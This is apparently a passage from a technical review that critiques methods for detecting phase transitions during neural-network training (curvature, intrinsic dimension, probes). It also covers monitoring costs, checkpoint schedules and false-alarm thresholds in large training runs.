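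$$C(H) = \frac{\operatorname{Tr}(H)}{\sqrt{r_{\text{eff}}}}$$

### What the curves showed

In all three models, the curvature score peaked early and then fell, while the dimension rose and levelled off. Aljaafari and colleagues place the phase transition where the two curves cross. The curves crossed near step 5,000 in the largest model and after step 30,000 in the smallest. Probe readings in the largest model's upper layers also shifted at around the time of the crossing.

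The toolkit paper's two-layer model developed somewhat differently. Its average dimension fell from 18 at step 500 to 12 at step 2,000, then rose to 16 at step 5,000 and 25 at step 10,000, and was 23 at step 25,000. The Hessian trace peaked early and declined, with an isolated spike near step 55,000. Probe confidence dipped for some roles between steps 10,000 and 25,000, although the model had been reliably predicting words of the right role since about step 10,000.

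The match in timing is loose. The largest changes in dimension came before step 10,000, while the probe dips came after it, in a window covering about a fifth of the 70,000-step run. The dimension also kept moving between 17 and 25 for the rest of training, so almost any dip would have fallen near a change in dimension. Some of that movement may be noise. If each estimate used one hidden state from each of 128 sentences, the standard error at a dimension of 25 would be about 2.2.

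Neither paper plots the three signals next to the training or validation loss, so the experiments cannot show that the signals revealed anything the loss did not. Yet the toolkit paper presents the ability to do so as their main advantage.

The supposed move from memorisation to general structure is also doubtful. After it, the largest model had a perplexity of 1.07, a loss of about 0.1 bits per token. If every position in the corpus has at least 0.5 bits of uncertainty, no model can get below a perplexity of 1.41 on unseen sentences. The evaluation probably included memorised sentences or easily predicted padding (filler tokens that bring short sentences to a fixed length). A plot of training loss against validation loss would have shown whether the models generalised at all.

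### The signal that failed

The original hypothesis included a fourth signal, mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Aljaafari and colleagues expected the mutual information between the input and the hidden states to fall as the model discarded surface detail. They also measured it between neighbouring layers.

They estimated it by training a small network $T$ to distinguish real pairs of input $x$ and hidden state $z$ from pairs in which the states had been shuffled. The estimate is

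$$\hat I = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[T(x,z)] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{T(x,z)}\big].$$

Aljaafari and colleagues trained a new $T$ for 200 iterations for every layer and measured step. The estimates fluctuated strongly. In the medium model, mutual information dipped near the crossing, but in the largest model the dip was missing between the last two layers. They concluded that the signal was too unstable to use and left it out of the main results.

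Better estimates of mutual information might not have helped. With dropout switched off, a transformer's hidden state is a deterministic function of its input. As long as no two inputs produce the same state, each state identifies its input. The mutual information between them then equals the entropy of the inputs, so it stays the same throughout training, however much the representation changes.

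Reporting the failure was useful, but agreement among three signals is weaker evidence if the researchers started with four and set aside the one that did not fit. The paper's conclusion still lists information-theoretic signals among those that shifted together.

### Where the two curves cross

The step where the dimension and curvature curves cross depends on the units of the loss. Suppose the dimension stays at 20 and the curvature score is $100{,}000/t$ at step $t$, with the loss in nats. The curves cross at step 5,000. Measuring the loss in bits multiplies the loss, the Hessian trace and the score by 1.44 but doesn't change the effective rank or the dimension, so the curves cross at about step 7,200 even though the model is the same.

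Some crossing is almost inevitable, because a curve that starts above another and ends below it must cross it, even if the two are unrelated. Curvature often falls after an early peak, as the toolkit paper acknowledges. Cross-entropy curvature also shrinks as a model becomes more confident in correct answers, and these models ended up extremely confident.

The score is also hard to interpret. Aljaafari and colleagues describe a low effective rank, in which a few directions dominate the curvature, as a sign of abstraction, and a high score as a sign of memorisation or reorganisation. But a low rank raises the score. With a trace of 100, for example, a fall in effective rank from 4 to 1 raises the score from 50 to 100, so the same change would count as evidence for both readings.

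A better marker would be the step at which each curve changes fastest. Converting nats to bits stretches the curvature curve vertically but leaves its steepest point at the same step. The steps for dimension and curvature could then be compared even though the two are measured on different scales.

### What the probes recorded

The paper calls its probes linear, but its appendix describes three-layer ReLU networks. The researchers trained the probes on the finished model and applied them to earlier checkpoints, so they were frozen probes. The probes' confidence can rise late in training just because the hidden states are becoming more like those of the finished model.

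This weakens the finding that the model's outputs settled before its representations did. The output test was also easier, since any word from the right category counted as correct. The toolkit loads its probes from a file, which is consistent with frozen probes, but the paper's appendix describes probes trained on checkpoints throughout the run. How to interpret the dips depends on which description is right.

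The plotted confidence is the probe's average output over a batch $B$:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} p(h(x))$$

This average does not measure whether the probe is right. In the paper's evaluation, about 36% of examples had the LOCATION label. A perfect probe would have an average output of 0.36, but so would a probe that ignored the hidden states and always output 0.36. The AGENT label applied to 96% of examples and PATIENT to 54%, so differences in confidence between roles may partly reflect how common each role is.

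The accuracy figures have the same weakness. In every layer of the largest model, the AGENT probe found all the positive examples, and 95.9% of its positive predictions were correct. But 268,576 of what appear to be 279,984 examples had an agent, which is also 95.9%, so a probe that always predicted an agent would have done equally well.

Several semantic labels also seem to duplicate word categories. PATIENT and transitive verbs each had 151,232 positive examples, and RELATION and prepositions each had 115,264. The RELATION and preposition probes had identical scores in every layer. Such probes may only detect that a sentence contains a certain kind of word, rather than show that the model represents who did what to whom.

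As a control, the researchers trained probes on networks with random weights and report performance near zero. That is surprising for AGENT, where the answer is nearly always yes, because a probe can learn to answer yes without any information from the hidden states.

### Seeds and conflicting settings

Aljaafari and colleagues repeated every experiment with at least five random seeds and reported averages. Averaging reduces noise but cannot show whether the signals changed together in each run. Suppose curvature drops at steps 3,000, 4,000, 5,000, 6,000 and 7,000 in five runs, while dimension rises at steps 7,000, 6,000, 5,000, 4,000 and 3,000 in the same runs, in order. The average step is 5,000 for both changes, but they coincide in only one run.

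The toolkit paper does not state how many seeds it used, and it gives three incompatible descriptions of the training run.

| | Main text | Appendix on the set-up | Appendix with the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 50,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Length | 70,000 steps | 500 epochs | 30 epochs |
| Approximate steps | 70,000 | 78,500–98,000 | under 6,000 |

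The worked example contains the reported dimensions, but its settings would have ended training before step 10,000 and rule out the curvature spike at step 55,000, so the actual run must have used other settings. The difference in learning rate matters especially for curvature, because a rate ten times lower allows about ten times as much curvature before training becomes unstable.

These discrepancies make the run hard to repeat, though the measurements may still be correct. There is also no evidence of how much the run's curves would vary with another seed.

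### Circuits that form gradually

*Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025), a later study by the same researchers, offers evidence against abrupt transitions. They looked for circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that together perform a task. They studied three Pythia models, with 14 million to one billion parameters, and a Llama model with about one billion.

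The researchers used pairs of prompts that differ only in the words indicating a role. "The courier delivered the package to the" should be followed by a destination such as "office", while "The courier delivered the package with the" should be followed by an instrument such as "truck". For each connection in the model, they estimated how much the loss would change if its signal came from the other prompt. They kept the 200 most important connections at each checkpoint and followed them through training.

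In the finished Pythia-1B, 20 components accounted for about 90% of the measured importance in each of the four main roles. The circuits' size and density changed fairly smoothly during training. The table shows when removing a circuit began to harm performance consistently, when its main components stopped changing much, and where the line fitted to the concentration of importance bent most clearly.

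| Role | Removal harms performance | Components settle | Bend (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary | not established | 50,000 | 10,000 (128–10,000) |
| Instrument | 32 | 128 | 50,000 (128–10,000) |
| Location | 128 | 128 | 10,000 (128–10,000) |
| Time | 512 | 5,000 | 5,000 (128–114,000) |

The wide intervals show only that the method could not locate a bend precisely. Aljaafari and colleagues interpret them as ruling out abrupt transitions, but a real jump can also produce wide intervals if noise hides it or it falls between widely spaced checkpoints. The estimate for instruments even lies outside its own interval. The smooth curves for circuit size and density are better evidence of gradual change.

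The order of events is also less clear than the paper suggests. In its table, the model depends on the circuits for instruments and time before they settle, and the two dates are the same for location, although the paper describes circuits as settling first. How well a circuit worked by itself rose and fell sharply during training, especially for beneficiaries, even though its structure changed gradually.

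The two sets of findings can both be true, since the models, texts and measurements differ. But the TRACE paper calls its pattern a fundamental property of how transformers learn from sequences. That claim is hard to maintain because semantic-role circuits develop gradually in larger models.

*Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) provides stronger evidence that behaviour can settle before the representation does. Wilam followed OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained largely on program code, through two trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. For each of 169 Python constructs, such as a `for` loop, Wilam identified the 5% of neurons that responded most specifically to it. Sixteen constructs had positions where the grammar constrains the next token, and at most of these positions the loss had levelled off within the first 4% of training.

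Yet the set of neurons kept changing for all 169 constructs until the last checkpoint. At 84 billion tokens, removing the current set raised the loss at those positions by 0.25 nats more than removing a random set did. At the end of training, the difference was 0.40 nats. By then, removing the set identified at 84 billion tokens had no clearly greater effect than removing random neurons. Linear probes identified constructs with more than 99% accuracy at all three checkpoints tested. The set of neurons can therefore keep changing while the output and probe score stay stable, and in this run the change did not happen at a single point in training.

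### How to show that signals are linked

Training with several seeds makes it possible to tell whether two signals are linked or just change at about the same step in every run. Suppose five runs have their sharpest fall in curvature at steps 3,000, 4,500, 6,000, 7,500 and 9,000, and their sharpest rise in dimension always comes 200 steps later. Pairing the curvature of one run with the dimension of another gives an average gap of 3,000 steps, so the 200-step gap within runs would be good evidence of a link. If mismatched pairs agreed just as well, the cause could be something common to all runs, such as the end of the learning-rate warm-up.

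Shared trends also need to be removed, and a simple case shows how misleading they can be. Let one signal rise by $\beta$ per measurement and another fall by $\beta$, each with independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Over $n$ measurements, their expected correlation is approximately

$$-\frac{\beta^2 V}{\beta^2 V + \sigma^2}, \qquad V = \frac{n^2-1}{12}.$$

A run of 70,000 steps with a measurement every 500 gives $n = 140$. Even if the drift per measurement is only a tenth of the noise, the correlation is about $-0.94$, while the correlation between changes from one measurement to the next is zero. The agreement that Ji and colleagues found between learning coefficients and a bracket probe mostly disappeared in the same way. Differences between neighbouring measurements are noisy, so repeating the comparison over longer intervals is worthwhile. A comparison at matched loss would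 also be useful.

A claim about timing should also come with a test of the detection method. Wilam generated two sets of prompts from the same design and used the difference between their results at one checkpoint as the unit of noise. The study also inserted artificial settling points into the measured curves. The method detected over 99% of the abrupt ones at every token count tested between 84 billion and 1.5 trillion, and it found none in unaltered curves. It missed gradual settling that began at one trillion tokens or later. A similar test on the TRACE curves, or on the bends in the circuit study, would show which transitions were detectable in those data.

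Signals that reliably change together may share a cause rather than affect each other. Aljaafari and colleagues acknowledge that TRACE establishes correlations, not causes. In one of their experiments, removing the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately, made curvature more volatile but didn't change when the supposed transition occurred. The extra fluctuations therefore seem to have had little effect on its timing.

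Some changes to a network's parameters alter one signal and leave the other two unchanged. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant changes the Hessian, but not the intrinsic dimension or probe readings in later layers. In a purely linear network, rotating the hidden states and adjusting the next layer to compensate can make a frozen probe fail without changing the TwoNN estimate or the Hessian's eigenvalues.

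To test whether one signal influences another during learning, researchers could train two branches from the same checkpoint and lower the learning rate in one. Curvature in that branch should then rise towards its new stability limit. If dimension and refitted probe scores match between the branches at equal loss, the change in curvature did not affect them. To test whether dimension affects curvature, researchers could limit the rank of the hidden states and compare the results with a control that has the same architecture but no limit, as Mehendale and Chopra did with weight matrices. Repeating both experiments with several seeds would show whether the effects exceed ordinary variation between runs.

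## Cost, schedule and false alarms

Measuring a network during training uses processors that could otherwise be training it. Every extra series of readings also brings more false alarms.

### A budget for seven billion parameters

Suppose a model with $N = 7$ billion parameters trains on 4 million tokens per step, and researchers measure it every 1,000 steps. A common rule of thumb is that a forward pass takes $2N$ arithmetic operations per token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Computing the gradient takes another $4N$, so training takes $6N$ in all. The 1,000 steps between two measurements then require

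$$6 \times (7\times10^9) \times (4\times10^6) \times 1{,}000 = 1.68\times10^{20} \text{ operations.}$$

Probes and TwoNN can use the same hidden states. Running 10,000 sequences of 128 tokens through the model to collect them takes $1.8\times10^{16}$ operations, or about 0.01% of the training compute. If the researchers keep one state per sequence and layer, analysing the states adds less than 1% to those operations, even with probes for 20 properties in each of 32 layers.

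Curvature takes more computation. The table assumes that a Hessian-vector product takes as much as two gradients.

| Measurement | Tokens per pass | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states for probes and TwoNN | 1.28 million | 0.01% |
| Critical sharpness, 6 forward passes | 4 million | 0.2% |
| Hessian trace, 10 random vectors | 4 million | 2% |
| Hessian trace, 10 random vectors | 100,000 | 0.05% |
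| Largest eigenvalues, 100 Lanczos steps | 4 million | 20% |
| Largest eigenvalues, 100 Lanczos steps | 100,000 | 0.5% |
| Local learning coefficient, 4,000 gradients | 100,000 | 10% |

The last row uses the number of gradients Hoogland and colleagues needed for their two-layer language model. The figures in the Lanczos rows may be too low, because Kalra and colleagues note that eigenvalue solvers can need hundreds of iterations and may still fail to converge. With 300 steps on a full batch, the share would be 60%.

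Operation counts leave out labeling time, memory and slower attention code. Labeling 1,000 probe examples for each of 20 properties takes a person about 170 hours at 30 seconds per example, though it only has to be done once. The Lanczos algorithm needs a lot of memory because each of its directions has as many entries as the model has parameters. At four bytes per entry, one direction takes 28 GB, and keeping all 100 to make sure they stay perpendicular takes 2.8 TB. Hessian-vector products also usually need slower attention code than training does.

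### Live measurements and saved checkpoints

With live measurements, researchers can adjust a run while it is still going and can use the optimiser's running averages. Saved checkpoints often lack these averages, as the public OLMo-2 checkpoints did. Kalra and colleagues worked around this with a 200-step procedure. At a batch size of 65,000 tokens, it would use about 0.65% of the training budget above, roughly three times as much as one live measurement on a full batch.

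Saved checkpoints, however, let researchers test properties that nobody thought of during the run, but storage limits how many they can keep. The largest of the six open language models in *K2-Horizon* (2026) has 375 billion parameters, and its final weights take up 758 GB. The developers published 68 checkpoints of this model, which was trained on about 17 trillion tokens in pretraining and mid-training. The checkpoints are at least 250 billion tokens apart on average, while the budget above allows a measurement every 4 billion.

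Saving hidden states takes much less space. For the seven-billion-parameter model, saving one state per sequence and layer takes about 2.6 GB per measurement. Researchers can later train probes for a new property on these states without running the model again, provided the saved texts contain examples of that property.

Some measures can't be computed during training. La Quang, Ugail and colleagues (2026), in *Training Deep Visual Networks Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, combine two activation measures into a stability index and suggest that it may settle before accuracy does. But they rescale each measure by its lowest and highest values over the whole run, so the published index could only be computed after the run ended, too late to act on it. For example, if a measure's lowest value is 0 and its highest so far is 0.8, a reading of 0.8 becomes 1. If the measure later reaches 1.6, the same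 reading becomes 0.5.

Other measures are available only after a delay. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) tests how well a network's recent parameter changes predict its next ones. On Pythia, the predictions extend five checkpoints ahead, so each reading is complete only 5,000 steps after the point it describes.

### When to measure

Training changes a model fastest at the beginning. The intrinsic dimension of Pythia's hidden states fell sharply before about step 1,000, so measuring once every 1,000 steps would have missed most of the fall. Pythia's developers saved checkpoints at step 0, at powers of two from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. Instabilities can also be more common early on. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a run in which the vast majority of loss spikes came in the first 40% of training.

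Pythia's schedule leaves a gap between steps 1,000 and 2,000, during which the amount of training doubles. Letting the interval between measurements grow with the step number can avoid such gaps. If each measurement comes 10% later than the last, 48 measurements cover steps 100 to 10,000. By then the interval has reached 1,000 steps and can stay there. Measuring just before and after any planned change to the learning rate, data mixture or context length also helps avoid mistaking its effect for a spontaneous transition.

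All three signals require fixed evaluation data. A second set of texts, used only to check alarms, helps show whether a change is specific to the first set.

Checkpoints also need checking, because a faulty one can cause a false alarm. Wang and colleagues found that the public Pythia-1B checkpoint for step 116,000 contains the wrong weights, apparently from a different run. The checkpoints at steps 115,000 and 117,000 closely resemble each other, so any measurement would show a sudden change at step 116,000 that reversed at step 117,000. Wang and colleagues excluded every reading that depended on the faulty file.

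### Hundreds of series

Probing 20 properties in 32 layers produces 640 series of readings. If each has a 1% chance of a false alarm at any measurement, the expected number is

$$640 \times 0.01 = 6.4$$

per checkpoint, or 6,400 over 1,000 checkpoints. Neighbouring layers tend to change together, so the false alarms will come in clusters, but their average number stays the same. To get only one per run, the error rate would have to be about one in 640,000. For normally distributed noise, this means a threshold 4.7 standard deviations above the mean. A few earlier runs are not enough to verify such a low rate.

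Requiring an alarm to persist is easier. If readings were independent, the chance of a series exceeding its 1% threshold three times in a row would be one in a million, which gives about 0.6 false alarms per run. The true rate would be higher because real readings often drift slowly, so one high value makes the next more likely. The rule also delays alarms by 2,000 steps. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) gives an example of a persistence rule. In a transformer with about 10 million parameters, sustained periods of high curvature along the gradient matched all seven loss spikes. This result is encouraging, but all seven spikes came from one run.

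### Setting the threshold

Earlier runs can provide a threshold that covers all 640 series at once. For each run, researchers put the series on a common scale and record the highest reading in any of them. The threshold is the highest of these maxima. If the new run is healthy and comparable to $n$ earlier ones, each of the $n + 1$ runs is equally likely to have the highest maximum, so the chance of any false alarm in the new run is

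$$\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

This is 4.8% with 20 earlier runs but 33% with two. Developers of large models rarely have 20. *No Second Run* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model and had two pilot runs, both much shorter than the main one, with changes to the data and training recipe between them.

Even a simple signal can behave differently from one normal run to another. In the K2-V2 run, the gradient norm rose until about halfway through training and then fell, although the developers note that it usually rises towards the end. A threshold based on the usual pattern would have been too loose late in this run, and one based on this run would raise false alarms in many others.

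Small models make it possible to check whether an alarm goes off consistently across seeds. If an alarm has a 20% chance of going off at random in the 2,000 steps before a transition, the chance that it does so in all five independent runs is about 0.03%. The alarm must also stay silent in runs without a transition, since one that always goes off would pass the five-run test.

When a measure has an unfamiliar scale, shuffled data can show how often it passes a threshold by chance. Wang and colleagues divided weight matrices into groups of 16 parameters and calculated how much of each group's next movement lay outside the directions of its last five updates. For a random movement in 16 dimensions, the expected fraction is about

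$$\sqrt{\frac{16-5}{16}} = 0.83.$$

A group counted as predictable if the fraction was below 0.7. In the image classifiers, 31.2% of groups passed, but about 25 percentage points of that was due to chance. For groups of 4,096 parameters, the random value of the fraction is 0.999, so almost none would pass by chance. The threshold's false-alarm rate therefore depends heavily on group size.

Their solution was to shuffle parameters between groups of the same size and set the threshold at the 5th percentile of the shuffled results. But this threshold can move. In Pythia-70M, the number of attention groups classed as predictable fell from 51 to 3 between steps 19,000 and 20,000. The groups' median reading barely changed, from 0.9959 to 0.9952, but the threshold dropped from 0.994 to 0.720. Plotting the threshold next to the measurement makes such a false event easy to recognise.

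Suppose 10 of 1,000 checkpoints have a real problem, and an alarm detects 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 2%. It flags 9 bad checkpoints and about 20 good ones. Most of these alarms are false, so an alarm is a poor reason to stop training. It is still a good reason to run a behavioural test as the final check, because researchers need to test only about 29 checkpoints instead of 1,000.

### Comparison with cheap signals

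Wang and colleagues compared one of their measures, the share of parameters that keep moving in the same direction, with two simpler quantities. The first was directedness, the straight-line distance from the parameters' starting point to their end point divided by the length of the path they took. Its correlation with the new measure was 0.978 across image classifiers trained in different ways.

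The second quantity needs only the loss, the learning rates $\eta_s$ and the gradients $g_s$ at each step $s$:

$$\frac{L_{\text{start}} - L_{\text{end}}}{\big(\sum_s \eta_s\big)\,\overline{\lVert g_s\rVert^2}}$$

The ratio is the actual fall in loss divided by the fall that gradient descent would produce if the gradients at successive steps all agreed. If these are 0.05 and 0.2, the ratio is 0.25. Its correlation with the new measure was 0.804.

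Wang and colleagues present these correlations as evidence that their new measure reflects real features of training. The correlations also mean that the measure adds little to monitoring the network as a whole, though it may still help locate a change in a particular layer or group of parameters.

Wu and Summa (2026), in *Model-Centric Diagnostics*, tested whether the gradient of a classifier's last layer can identify the best checkpoint without validation data. For one batch of $B$ examples, the gradient is

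$$\frac{1}{B}(P - Y)Z^\top,$$

where $P$ contains the predicted probabilities, $Y$ the correct labels and $Z$ the hidden states. It shrinks as the predictions approach the labels, so it is closely related to the training loss. Over the course of training, the norm of this gradient had an average correlation of −0.85 with validation accuracy in seven image classifiers, though shared trends may account for much of that.

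Choosing a checkpoint is a harder test. With the same settings for all seven classifiers, the checkpoint with the smallest gradient was on average 4.24 percentage points less accurate than the best one available. Tuning the settings for each classifier reduced the gap to 1.12 points, but Wu and Summa call that result an optimistic bound. The gradient generally predicted accuracy and loss at least as well as the model's confidence did. In a separate experiment on an image generator, two simple rules, taking the last checkpoint or the one with the lowest loss, did only slightly worse than the gradient. Wu and Summa describe all these experiments as illustrative.

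Comparisons of early-warning signals have to include timing. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) tracks the difference between the probabilities computed by the training code and those computed by the code that generates the model's answers. In a reinforcement-learning run with a deliberately introduced distortion, this difference grew noticeably before the gradient norm or the entropy of the output looked abnormal. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a run with a deliberate fault in low-precision attention code. The spectrum of the parameter updates became abnormal about 4,000 steps before the loss rose, while the loss and gradient norm were still falling. Deliberate faults are useful for measuring lead times because their cause is known, but measuring a false-alarm rate requires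 healthy runs.

### What large training runs record

There is little public evidence that developers of large models routinely track probes, intrinsic dimension or the Hessian, and the monitoring they describe is mostly simpler. K2-V2's developers tracked loss spikes, gradient norms and parameter norms, and flagged a spike when the loss had a standardised score above 5. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on further training of DeepSeek models, describes a dashboard that updated every 500 steps with the loss, the gradient norm and results from tests on fixed data, including 200 Python problems and a general text corpus. The developers inspected the results by hand, and a lasting decline in the Python score could lead them to pause training or change the data.

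*No Second Run* shows why it can help to look at individual layers. The model is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks (experts). In the second pilot run, layers 15 and 18 distributed tokens very unevenly among their experts, although the average over all layers looked normal. AI agents found the problem while scanning the training metrics. The team traced each anomaly to a suspected cause, applied a fix and checked whether the anomaly disappeared. At one trillion tokens, the average benchmark score rose from 51.96 in the second pilot to 56.83 in the main run, but the data and recipe had also changed, so the gain cannot be credited to monitoring alone.

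The K2-Horizon checkpoints could help test internal signals on larger models. Five of the six models kept a constant learning rate until the end of pretraining, which removes one common cause of rising curvature. Four trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, including two pairs that received identical batches. Researchers could therefore compare models of different sizes or designs without differences in the data. But the published checkpoints of the seven-billion-parameter model are on average more than 300 billion tokens apart, which is too far apart to time a short transition.
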